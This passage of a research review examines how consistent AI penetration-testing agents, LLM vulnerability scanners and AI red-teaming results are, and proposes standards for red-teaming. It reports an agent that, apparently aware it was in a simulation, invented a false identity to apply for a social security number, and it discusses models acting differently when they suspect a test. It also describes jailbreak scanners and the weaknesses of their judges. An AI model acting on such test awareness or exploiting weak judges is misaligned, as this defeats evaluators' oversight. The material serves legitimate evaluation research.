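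The bound applies to the steps an agent takes, but two runs can take different steps and still find the same vulnerabilities. Longer tests also give an agent more chances to lose something it needs later. A review of 111 studies, reported in Markovic's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026), found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack.

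### 400 attacks on one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run in March 2026. Four models released in 2024 and 2025 each attacked the same target 100 times. The target had three planted weaknesses: a database injection flaw in the Juice Shop website, a guessable password for remote login, and a file server that let anyone read a list of credentials. The instructions named the tools to use and the order of attack, and each run could last up to 25 steps.

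The table shows how many of the three weaknesses the runs exploited. The last column gives the number of different sequences of attack stages among each model's 100 runs.

| Model | All three | Two | One | None | Different sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 | 98 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 | 69 |

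Two randomly chosen Gemini runs would exploit exactly the same weaknesses about 73% of the time, compared with at most 46% for GPT-4o-mini and at most 27% for qwen.

Claude's failures came from overloaded Anthropic servers, which returned at least one error in 42 of its runs. The other 58 runs all exploited all three weaknesses. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0 because of an oversight, while the other models ran at 0.3. Its error-free runs still had the most consistent outcomes, so a low temperature is not the only way to get consistent results.

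GPT-4o-mini shows how little the steps need to match. Its 56 fully successful runs followed 56 different sequences.

Early choices could still greatly affect the results. In 8 runs, Gemini's first scan reported that the machine seemed to be down. Gemini stopped without trying the option that would have got around the problem, so it missed all three weaknesses. Qwen's most common failure was marking the job as finished too soon, which happened in 52 runs.

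Where an agent started also affected which attacks were available to it later. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen usually started with the file server, and in about half their runs they tried the credentials they found there on the remote login. Claude and Gemini usually started with the website and guessed the login password before they reached the file server, so they never reused the credentials. Memory can't fully explain this difference. Qwen had access to its whole conversation and the other three had only about the last five exchanges, but GPT-4o-mini still reused credentials.

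The target was simple, and the software running the agents intervened when they repeated themselves or got stuck. An open-ended test would probably produce more variation. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. Even with 30 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Ten scans of the same code

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, measured repeatability on a task with many more possible findings. Their scanner, BugStone-E2E, uses fixed rules based on past vulnerabilities to pick out suspicious places in source code, and a language model then judges whether each is vulnerable. They scanned an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library for Python, ten times with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model received the same 8,115 places in every run, so the differences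 between runs came from its verdicts.

The ten runs reported similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147 each, but the findings themselves varied. Together, the runs reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, two runs shared about 102 findings, roughly 60% of the distinct findings in the pair.

The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 93.1% of the places. The overlap in findings is much lower because the model rejected most places in every run, and shared rejections don't count as shared findings.

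An average run contained 55.3% of the pooled findings. Three runs together contained 75.8%, and five contained 85.7%. Chao2 is a statistical method that estimates a total from the number of findings seen in exactly one run and in exactly two. By that estimate, this scanner would report about 302 findings if it kept running, so ten runs had produced about 80% of what it was likely to report.

### Why some findings keep coming back

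Several rules can point to the same place in the code, so the model may judge that place more than once in a run. Of the findings supported by more than one judgment, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those supported by only one.

One reason is that extra judgments give the model more chances to report the problem. Suppose the test is run ten times, and the model has a 70% chance of calling a piece of code vulnerable each time it checks. With one check per run, the finding has a 3% chance of appearing in all ten runs. With three independent checks per run, it has a 97% chance of appearing in each run and a 76% chance of appearing in all ten. The model is also more likely to flag an obvious problem every time, so several supporting judgments suggest that the case was not borderline.

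The first reason applies only if the judgments are reasonably independent. The model worked through the code in small batches, each covering one rule and one file. Its judgments within a batch tended to change together from run to run, while those in different batches changed independently. Two judgments from the same batch may therefore give little more information than one.

A user can count supporting judgments after a single scan to predict which findings would recur without repeating the scan, though findings that recur may still be false.

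### Consistent findings can be wrong

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), the security company Snyk tested Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten small JavaScript applications. It ran the models in five configurations, repeated each configuration five times on each application, and compared the findings with those of its own static scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 (84.8%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, only 22 (13.7%) appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

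The reference was only what Snyk's product reports, so whether a finding matched it doesn't establish whether the vulnerability is real. The two percentages also depend on different counting rules. A finding matched the reference if it named the same type of vulnerability, even in a different part of the application. An unmatched finding counted as recurring only if the type, file and line were all the same. If a model reported one such flaw on line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next, the flaw would count as two unstable findings. This stricter rule probably makes the gap between the percentages look larger than it is.

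Two of the unmatched findings show that a consistently reported vulnerability may or may not be real. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database injection in a function that only printed the query and returned an empty list, with no database behind it. In another, all 25 runs reported a database injection that Snyk's scanner missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. If each configuration reported the same line every time, these two cases account for 10 of the 22 unmatched findings that always recurred.

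An agent can also miss the same vulnerability every time. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from around early 2026 on the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. The study used five prompts and ran every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result in all three runs for 95% of plugin and prompt combinations, compared with 85% for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for the Qwen models. But Gemini found the known vulnerability in only 48% of its attempts, compared with 63% for Opus.

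In 90 attempts, no model found the vulnerability in the Responsive Lightbox plugin. The plugin first made a visitor's text safe to display, then altered it and made it dangerous again. Models that examined this code saw the first step and concluded the code was safe. The attack also needed a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to ignore it.

These identical failures count as consistent results, so leaving out that plugin lowers consistency to 93% for Gemini, 80% for GPT-5.4, 67% for Opus and 33% for Qwen. Totals can also be misleading. Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability in exactly 35% of cases in each of the three rounds, though many individual results changed.

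### Newer models tested twice

The study with the newest models is *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* by Galea Curmi and Wilde (October 2026). It tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Each combination scanned about 150 files twice, all from a working application that passes requests to AI models. The researchers merged duplicate reports and required a working demonstration of each new vulnerability before counting it, which left 265 distinct vulnerabilities.

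Two runs of the same combination overlapped by between 0.35 and 0.83. Both extremes came from the two models that found the fewest vulnerabilities, and the other 22 combinations were between 0.41 and 0.62. The table shows some of the combinations, with the capture-recapture estimate a buyer would get from the two runs.

| Model | First run | Second run | In both | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
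| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 0.51 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 0.62 | 137 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 0.58 | 128 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 57 | 0.52 | 121 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83 | 77 | 60 | 0.60 | 107 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 0.46 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 | 23 |

Gemma had the highest overlap between runs but found less than a tenth of the pooled vulnerabilities. Its second run found everything the first had, so the estimate suggests that none remained. Even the estimate from GLM-5.3's runs, 178, is far below the 265 vulnerabilities that the combinations found together. Repeated runs of one model miss the same kinds of vulnerabilities, so the estimates are too low, just as they are when two firms both fail to get past a login page.

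These overlaps are higher than the roughly 0.1 between two human professionals on the university network, but reviewing 150 files is a much narrower task than choosing where to look among 8,000 machines.

Newer models were not clearly more consistent. The overlap between a model's two runs was 0.57 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46 for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It was 0.56 for GPT-5.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 used a different reasoning setting in the second run. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be more or less consistent.

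Some of the variation may have come from the models' reviews of their own work. The researchers counted a finding only after the model had confirmed it in a separate session. An audit of 12 of the combinations found that the models had rejected 1,232 reports. Later review judged 680 of these to be correct, although many duplicated findings the model had kept. A vulnerability could therefore be missing from a run because the model had found it and then wrongly rejected it.

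### What repetition and pooling cost

Each gpt-5-mini scan of Pillow cost about $161 at August 2026 prices. The second scan added 32 findings on average, at about $5 each, and the third added 18, at about $9 each. A tenth scan would add five or six, at about $29 each. These prices exclude checking whether the findings are real, which may well cost more.

Running a cheap model several times produced more findings for the money than running an expensive one once. A single scan with GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported 127 findings, while five scans with gpt-5-mini cost about $805 and would report around 208. Together, the ten gpt-5-mini scans reported 97% to 99% of what GPT-5.5 and the two GPT-5.6 models reported. This result may depend on the task, because the fixed rules determined where the model looked and it only had to make fairly narrow judgments.

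Prices also differed widely in the 24-combination study. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $23 and found 130 confirmed vulnerabilities between them. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 cost about $205 and found 105. These amounts cover the scans and the models' own reviews but not the independent confirmation.

Pooling results from different systems can reveal vulnerabilities that repeated runs of one system would miss. In the same study, the best combination found 160 of the 265 vulnerabilities in its two runs, and 38 were found by only one combination. Wu and colleagues also compared AI scanners on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, for which they could identify 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed. BugStone-E2E found 33 of them with gpt-5-mini. Adding its results with another model, Kimi K2.5, raised the total to 35, and adding three scanners with different designs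 raised it to 43.

Changing the model inside one scanner helped less than adding other scanners, but the comparison covered only one target and added three scanners and only one model. Using more scanners also takes more work, since a buyer has to set up each one and identify which findings describe the same flaw.

### What fixed procedures change

A fixed procedure can make results more consistent without extra runs. Noumi and colleagues recommend sorting files by rule before giving them to the model, limiting the number of steps, and requiring answers in a set format. They also recommend a lookup table for severity ratings, so that the same finding isn't rated High in one report and Medium in the next. They report no measurements of how much these steps help.

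In the Pillow experiment, Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security scanner ten times on the same code, and its findings recurred much less than those of BugStone-E2E. BugStone-E2E's fixed rules may explain the difference, but the evidence is indirect, since the scanners also differed in design and reported findings at different stages.

Narrower instructions can improve detection as well. In the WordPress experiment, prompts that named the type of vulnerability generally did better than open-ended ones, while longer and more detailed prompts made little difference overall. A tester who doesn't know which type to expect would need to run a separate prompt for each likely one, which multiplies the cost.

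A fixed procedure may also exclude vulnerabilities before the model can examine them. The version of Pillow that Wu and colleagues scanned had 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. The fixed rules never selected 14 of these, eight of them because no rule covered that type of weakness. A filter removed two more, so only five reached the model. Further scans with the same rules would miss the other 16 every time.

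### More findings without more vulnerabilities

A typical scan of Pillow reported one of those five vulnerabilities, and the ten scans together reported four, so repetition helped. But the ten scans found only 19% of the 21 known vulnerabilities, even though they had produced about 80% of the findings the scanner was ever likely to report.

The 243 pooled findings also can't be counted as 243 vulnerabilities, because nobody tested them on running software. On 14 other projects, Wu and colleagues put 2,125 of BugStone-E2E's findings through a further stage, in which an agent tried to trigger each problem. That stage rejected 1,099 findings and produced evidence from running software for 644.

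Pooling findings from repeated runs can make the list less accurate as it grows. If a scanner finds the same 10 real vulnerabilities in every run and adds 5 new false positives each time, one run gives 15 findings, two thirds of them real. Ten runs give 60 findings, but only the same 10, or a sixth, are real. Real scanners are less extreme, but false findings that appear only once still build up faster in a pool than real ones that recur.

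Keeping only findings that appear in at least two runs would remove many one-off mistakes, but also many real vulnerabilities that are hard to find. The Linux kernel flaw that o3 found in 8% of its runs would have a 57% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, but only a 19% chance of appearing twice or more. Testing every finding with a working attack, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did for new findings, lets a buyer keep rare findings that are real, as long as someone can pay for the testing and run the attacks safely.

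## What this implies for standards in AI red-teaming

When the target is an AI system, the attacks are mostly prompts, and a person, a text-matching rule or another AI model judges whether each one worked. Reports usually give an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful. Readers tend to treat this rate as a measure of the system's safety, which makes sense only if another competent team would have reported a similar rate.

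### Four scanners on the same models

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four automated red-teaming tools on the same four language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around a model's restrictions, and the table shows how often each tool reported that one had worked.

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
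|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

According to Giskard and PyRIT, GPT-4o resisted more than nine in ten jailbreaks, but according to Garak and CyberSecEval, it resisted about half. The scanners also ranked the models differently. Three ranked Command R as the most vulnerable of the four models, but PyRIT ranked it close to the safest.

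These models and scanner versions are old. Each scanner also sent its own attacks and judged the responses in its own way, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the scanners to disagree. A low rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand responses by hand and found that the scanners' judges made errors in up to 37% of cases when detecting successful attacks. One of Garak's rules, for example, looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and misjudged a response that left out the colon.

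The choice of attacker also affects tests for discrimination. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found that how discriminatory a model appeared depended heavily on the red team, including which AI model wrote the attacks.

Instructions also affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. They then wrote 45 versions of instructions from five real templates and used them to attack five models, keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). But with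 only five templates, some other difference between them could explain these gaps.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions account for nearly as much of the variation in success as the choice of target model. Much of that effect comes from the type of harm the instructions asked for, which is a difference in scope more than in wording. Changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Differences in scope also affect the results of ordinary penetration tests.

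### Who decides that an attack worked

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) applied different judges to the same responses to isolate the effect of judging. They ran 25 categories of Garak's attacks against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own judges, mostly text-matching rules, disagreed with the language model Grok 4.1 on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

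A third judge, GPT-5.2, then labelled the responses in the 22 disputed categories. It agreed with Grok 89% of the time and with Garak's judges 72% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Grok are both language models, so they may share some mistakes, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is. But shared mistakes can't explain the whole difference. In one category, Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2 on only 2% of responses, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of a sample of 200.

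*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for AI judges. The study collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four AI judges tested did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

The sample was unusually hard, because people labelled only responses that a fifth AI judge had already flagged as harmful. They judged 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Plain refusals, which are presumably easier to judge, were mostly missing. The study is therefore good evidence that AI judges are unreliable on borderline responses, but it doesn't show that they are close to random on everything a model writes.

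Some judges do produce similar totals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled about 3,150 responses in ten languages. GPT-4o called 417 unsafe and Haiku 478, a gap of about two percentage points. The two judges could still have flagged different responses.

Agreement also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harms such as violence.

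In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an international network of government AI institutes compared AI judges with human annotators in tests of AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One AI judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people counted this as a failure, but some AI judges did not.

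The human annotators also disagreed with each other at times. One might see harm in an agent's actions where another saw none, and in doubtful cases some chose pass or fail while others preferred "not applicable". The tasks raised questions with no settled answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Security testers who disagree about whether a database injection works can usually try it and find out, but rerunning a prompt won't settle whether its answer is harmful.

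### How an AI target differs from a network

Language models can also respond differently to the same prompt. In another part of the institutes' exercise, two models each tried 79 hacking tasks ten times. One solved 39 of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 45. The tasks had definite solutions, so disagreement between judges can't explain the variation. When an AI agent does the testing, its behavior varies as well as that of the model being tested.

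The target may also change between tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because their developers often update or withdraw them without notice. A second team that tests the same chatbot a month later may be testing a different model. If the first team's attack no longer works, the second team can't tell whether the attack was a fluke or the developer has fixed the problem.

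Small differences in setup can change test results even when the model is the same. Three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gave Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. Singapore's institute measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how they extracted the model's answers and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%.

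The test was not red-teaming, and every problem had a known answer. It is encouraging that three expert teams could reach close agreement once they compared their work in detail, but worrying that a reader with only two separate reports would have had no way to find the mistake.

A model may also suspect it is being tested. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed aware that its environment was simulated. One agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have refused if it had thought the request was real. Other models might behave better when they suspect a test. Either way, two red teams could agree closely and both be wrong about how the system behaves in ordinary use.

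More realistic tests may reduce this problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) used environments built from widely used software for connecting agents to email, databases and other tools. Some behaviour still suggested that the agents knew they were in a simulation.

### When attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately.

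Published comparisons often fail the first condition. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study sampled one response per harmful request for the rival and 392 for its own method. For its own method, it counted a request as a success if the response a scoring model ranked highest was harmful. A model with a 1% chance of complying each time would have a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method is better.

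Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses very random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, though that study used a different judge.

Another problem was that the requests were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but not all of them clearly did. A model can therefore score badly on such a test by giving helpful answers to acceptable requests. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

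An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a developer has a very large pool of harmful requests. The model always refuses half of them. For another 40%, it gives a full answer 5% of the time and a partial answer 5% of the time. For the last 10%, it gives a full answer half the time and a partial answer the other half. The table shows the success rate under different rules.

| A request counts as a success if the model complies | Full answers only | Partial answers count too |
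|---|---|---|
| on a single try | 7% | 14% |
| at least once in 10 tries | 26% | 36% |
| at least once in 50 tries | 47% | 50% |

All six figures correctly describe the same model. The single-try rate is closer to what one casual user would experience, and the 50-try rate is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

Repeated tries also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge recognises every full answer but wrongly flags 1% of all other responses, independently each time. With a single try, the reported rate for full answers rises from 7% to 8%. With 50 tries, it rises from 47% to 68%, because the judge has 50 chances to raise a false alarm on each request.

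The number of requests also affects the reported success rate. A team that tried 20 requests from the pool once each would have a 23% chance of reporting no successes and a 16% chance of reporting a rate of 15% or more. With 1,000 requests, it would usually report between 5% and 9%. Repeating the same 20 requests would not solve this, because it would give the team no information about the rest of the pool.

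Rates can mislead even when two teams use the same requests, number of tries and judge. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge flags) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each comply half the time and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The reported compliance rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to flag its responses, whether or not the attack succeeded.

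If both of the judge's error rates are known, the result can be corrected by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-alarm rate. For the first system, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. But someone has to check a sample of each system's responses by hand, and a single accuracy figure for the judge is not enough.

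### What current standards would address

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. Several bodies are now writing guidance. Part 7 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* will cover terms, risks, objectives, types of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out assessments. Part 8 deals with systems that generate text, and includes methods for analysing results and advice on documenting them. ISO's catalogue lists Part 8 as an approved work item with a working draft, and the Serbian standards institute lists Part 7 as an approved work item.

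OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides an assessment into the model, the safeguards and other software around it, the wider infrastructure, and the system's behaviour in use. The institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also published guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a section on defining objectives and selecting evaluations.

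In the US, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

The table matches these efforts to the sources of variation they could reduce.

| Source of variation | Relevant provision | What it would need to specify |
|---|---|---|
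| Scope | ISO/IEC Part 7 on risks and types of attack; OWASP's four areas | The harms to look for, and whether to test the model alone or the whole product |
| Attempts | ISO/IEC Part 8 on analysing results | The number of requests, the tries for each, and the model version and settings |
| Judging | ISO/IEC Part 8 on interpreting results | What counts as success, and the judge's error rates on each system |
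| Reporting | ISO/IEC Part 8 on documentation | The instructions, failed attempts and enough detail to repeat each attack |
| Tester competence | The six companies' outside auditors | How auditors show that they can find problems |

Scope is the easiest of these to standardise, at least in principle. If every team had to cover OWASP's four areas, one team couldn't test only the model while another tested the finished product. Teams could still look for different harms within an area.

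Baek and colleagues offer a practical method for judging. The Singapore and Korean institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and made them factual where they could. They preferred "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to a general ban on disclosing sensitive information, because two judges are more likely to agree on whether an email contains an API key. They also marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never reached the risky step. Otherwise, an agent that failed to send an email would pass the criterion for not disclosing API keys.

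Brokman and colleagues propose a minimum accuracy for scanners' judges. A scanner whose judge fell below it for one type of vulnerability would not qualify to test for that type, even if it had suitable attacks. This resembles the payment-card industry's test for scanning vendors, and would take fairly little effort to run because all the judges could assess the same stored responses. The test would need fresh responses regularly, since a judge that works well on one model may do badly on another.

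Feffer and colleagues want red teams to disclose their instructions, or at least describe them where publishing the exact text could help attackers. Disclosure would help readers understand why results differ, though it would not make them agree. Feffer and colleagues also found evidence that definitions of harm make an AI attacker less successful. If this holds, a standard should require definitions for the judge, but not necessarily in the attacker's instructions.

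Hiring outside auditors may reduce a company's influence over the result, but it doesn't ensure that the auditors are skilled. In the BuggyCart experiment, all four approved vendors missed serious flaws. One way to test auditors' skill directly is to train a model to misbehave in several specific ways and count how many each auditor finds.

### Whether testers should find the same things

One reason to aim for agreement between auditors is that regulators use test results to make decisions. A regulator may want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one, or whether it falls below a limit. The regulator can't answer either question if changing the auditor affects the result more than changing the model does. Developers could also shop around for a lenient auditor, which a uniform test would make harder. The institutes' maths exercise suggests that teams can agree closely when they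 share their methods.

One objection to a fixed test is that red-teamers may agree on its results but miss everything outside it. Developers could also train a model to refuse the test's known attacks without making it much safer against new ones. The organiser could keep the prompts secret and replace them often, as the payment-card council says it does with its test network. That would limit such training, but it would not help with harms the organiser hasn't thought of.

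*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) draws the same distinction. It gave Nvidia's safety framework 0% for open-ended red-teaming by outsiders, although Nvidia supports Garak and uses it to assess models before release. Garak searches for known types of vulnerability, but the criterion required qualified experts to look for risks that nobody had considered.

The alternative is to set minimum requirements for every test and otherwise leave testers free to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", in which a single example can establish that a system is capable of some harmful behaviour, whatever the success rate. For that purpose, a second team that repeats the first team's work adds little. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that red-teaming needs people with varied backgrounds to cover the range of possible harms,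 and recommends including members of the public alongside experts. Evidence from ordinary security testing supports this view, since the ten professionals who tested the university network found far more together than any of them did alone.

Diversity in testing can become an excuse for poor work, because a team that finds very little can always say it looked somewhere else. Requiring a minimum set of tests helps only if someone checks that the team completed it, and busy testers may do nothing beyond it. In the OpenMRS study, a tester who stopped at the end of the script would have missed most of the known vulnerabilities.

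Hiring several teams doesn't guarantee variety either. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team found fully manual testing had become impractical and now relies heavily on the automation framework PyRIT. Other teams face the same pressure to automate. If they all use the same few tools and attacking models, a buyer who hires five teams could get much the same search from each. No published experiment seems to have measured how much the findings of several human red teams overlap on one AI system, so nobody knows how many teams would be enough.

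The two aims conflict less if a standard treats searching for problems separately from measuring them. Each team could search in its own way beyond a required minimum. A second team would then rerun each reported attack on the same model version, with the same criteria for success and a fixed number of tries. The standard could reasonably require results to agree at that stage, and a difference too large to be chance would mean that someone had made a mistake or changed the setup. Auditors could also add successful attacks to a set they run on every later version, which would give regulators a consistent comparison over time.

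This arrangement costs more than a single audit and requires developers to keep old versions available. It also leaves the hardest judgments unresolved, because two teams can repeat an attack exactly and still disagree about whether the response is harmful. For those cases, a standard could require several people to judge each response independently and publish how many considered it harmful, so that readers can see which part of the success rate depends on disputed judgments of harm.
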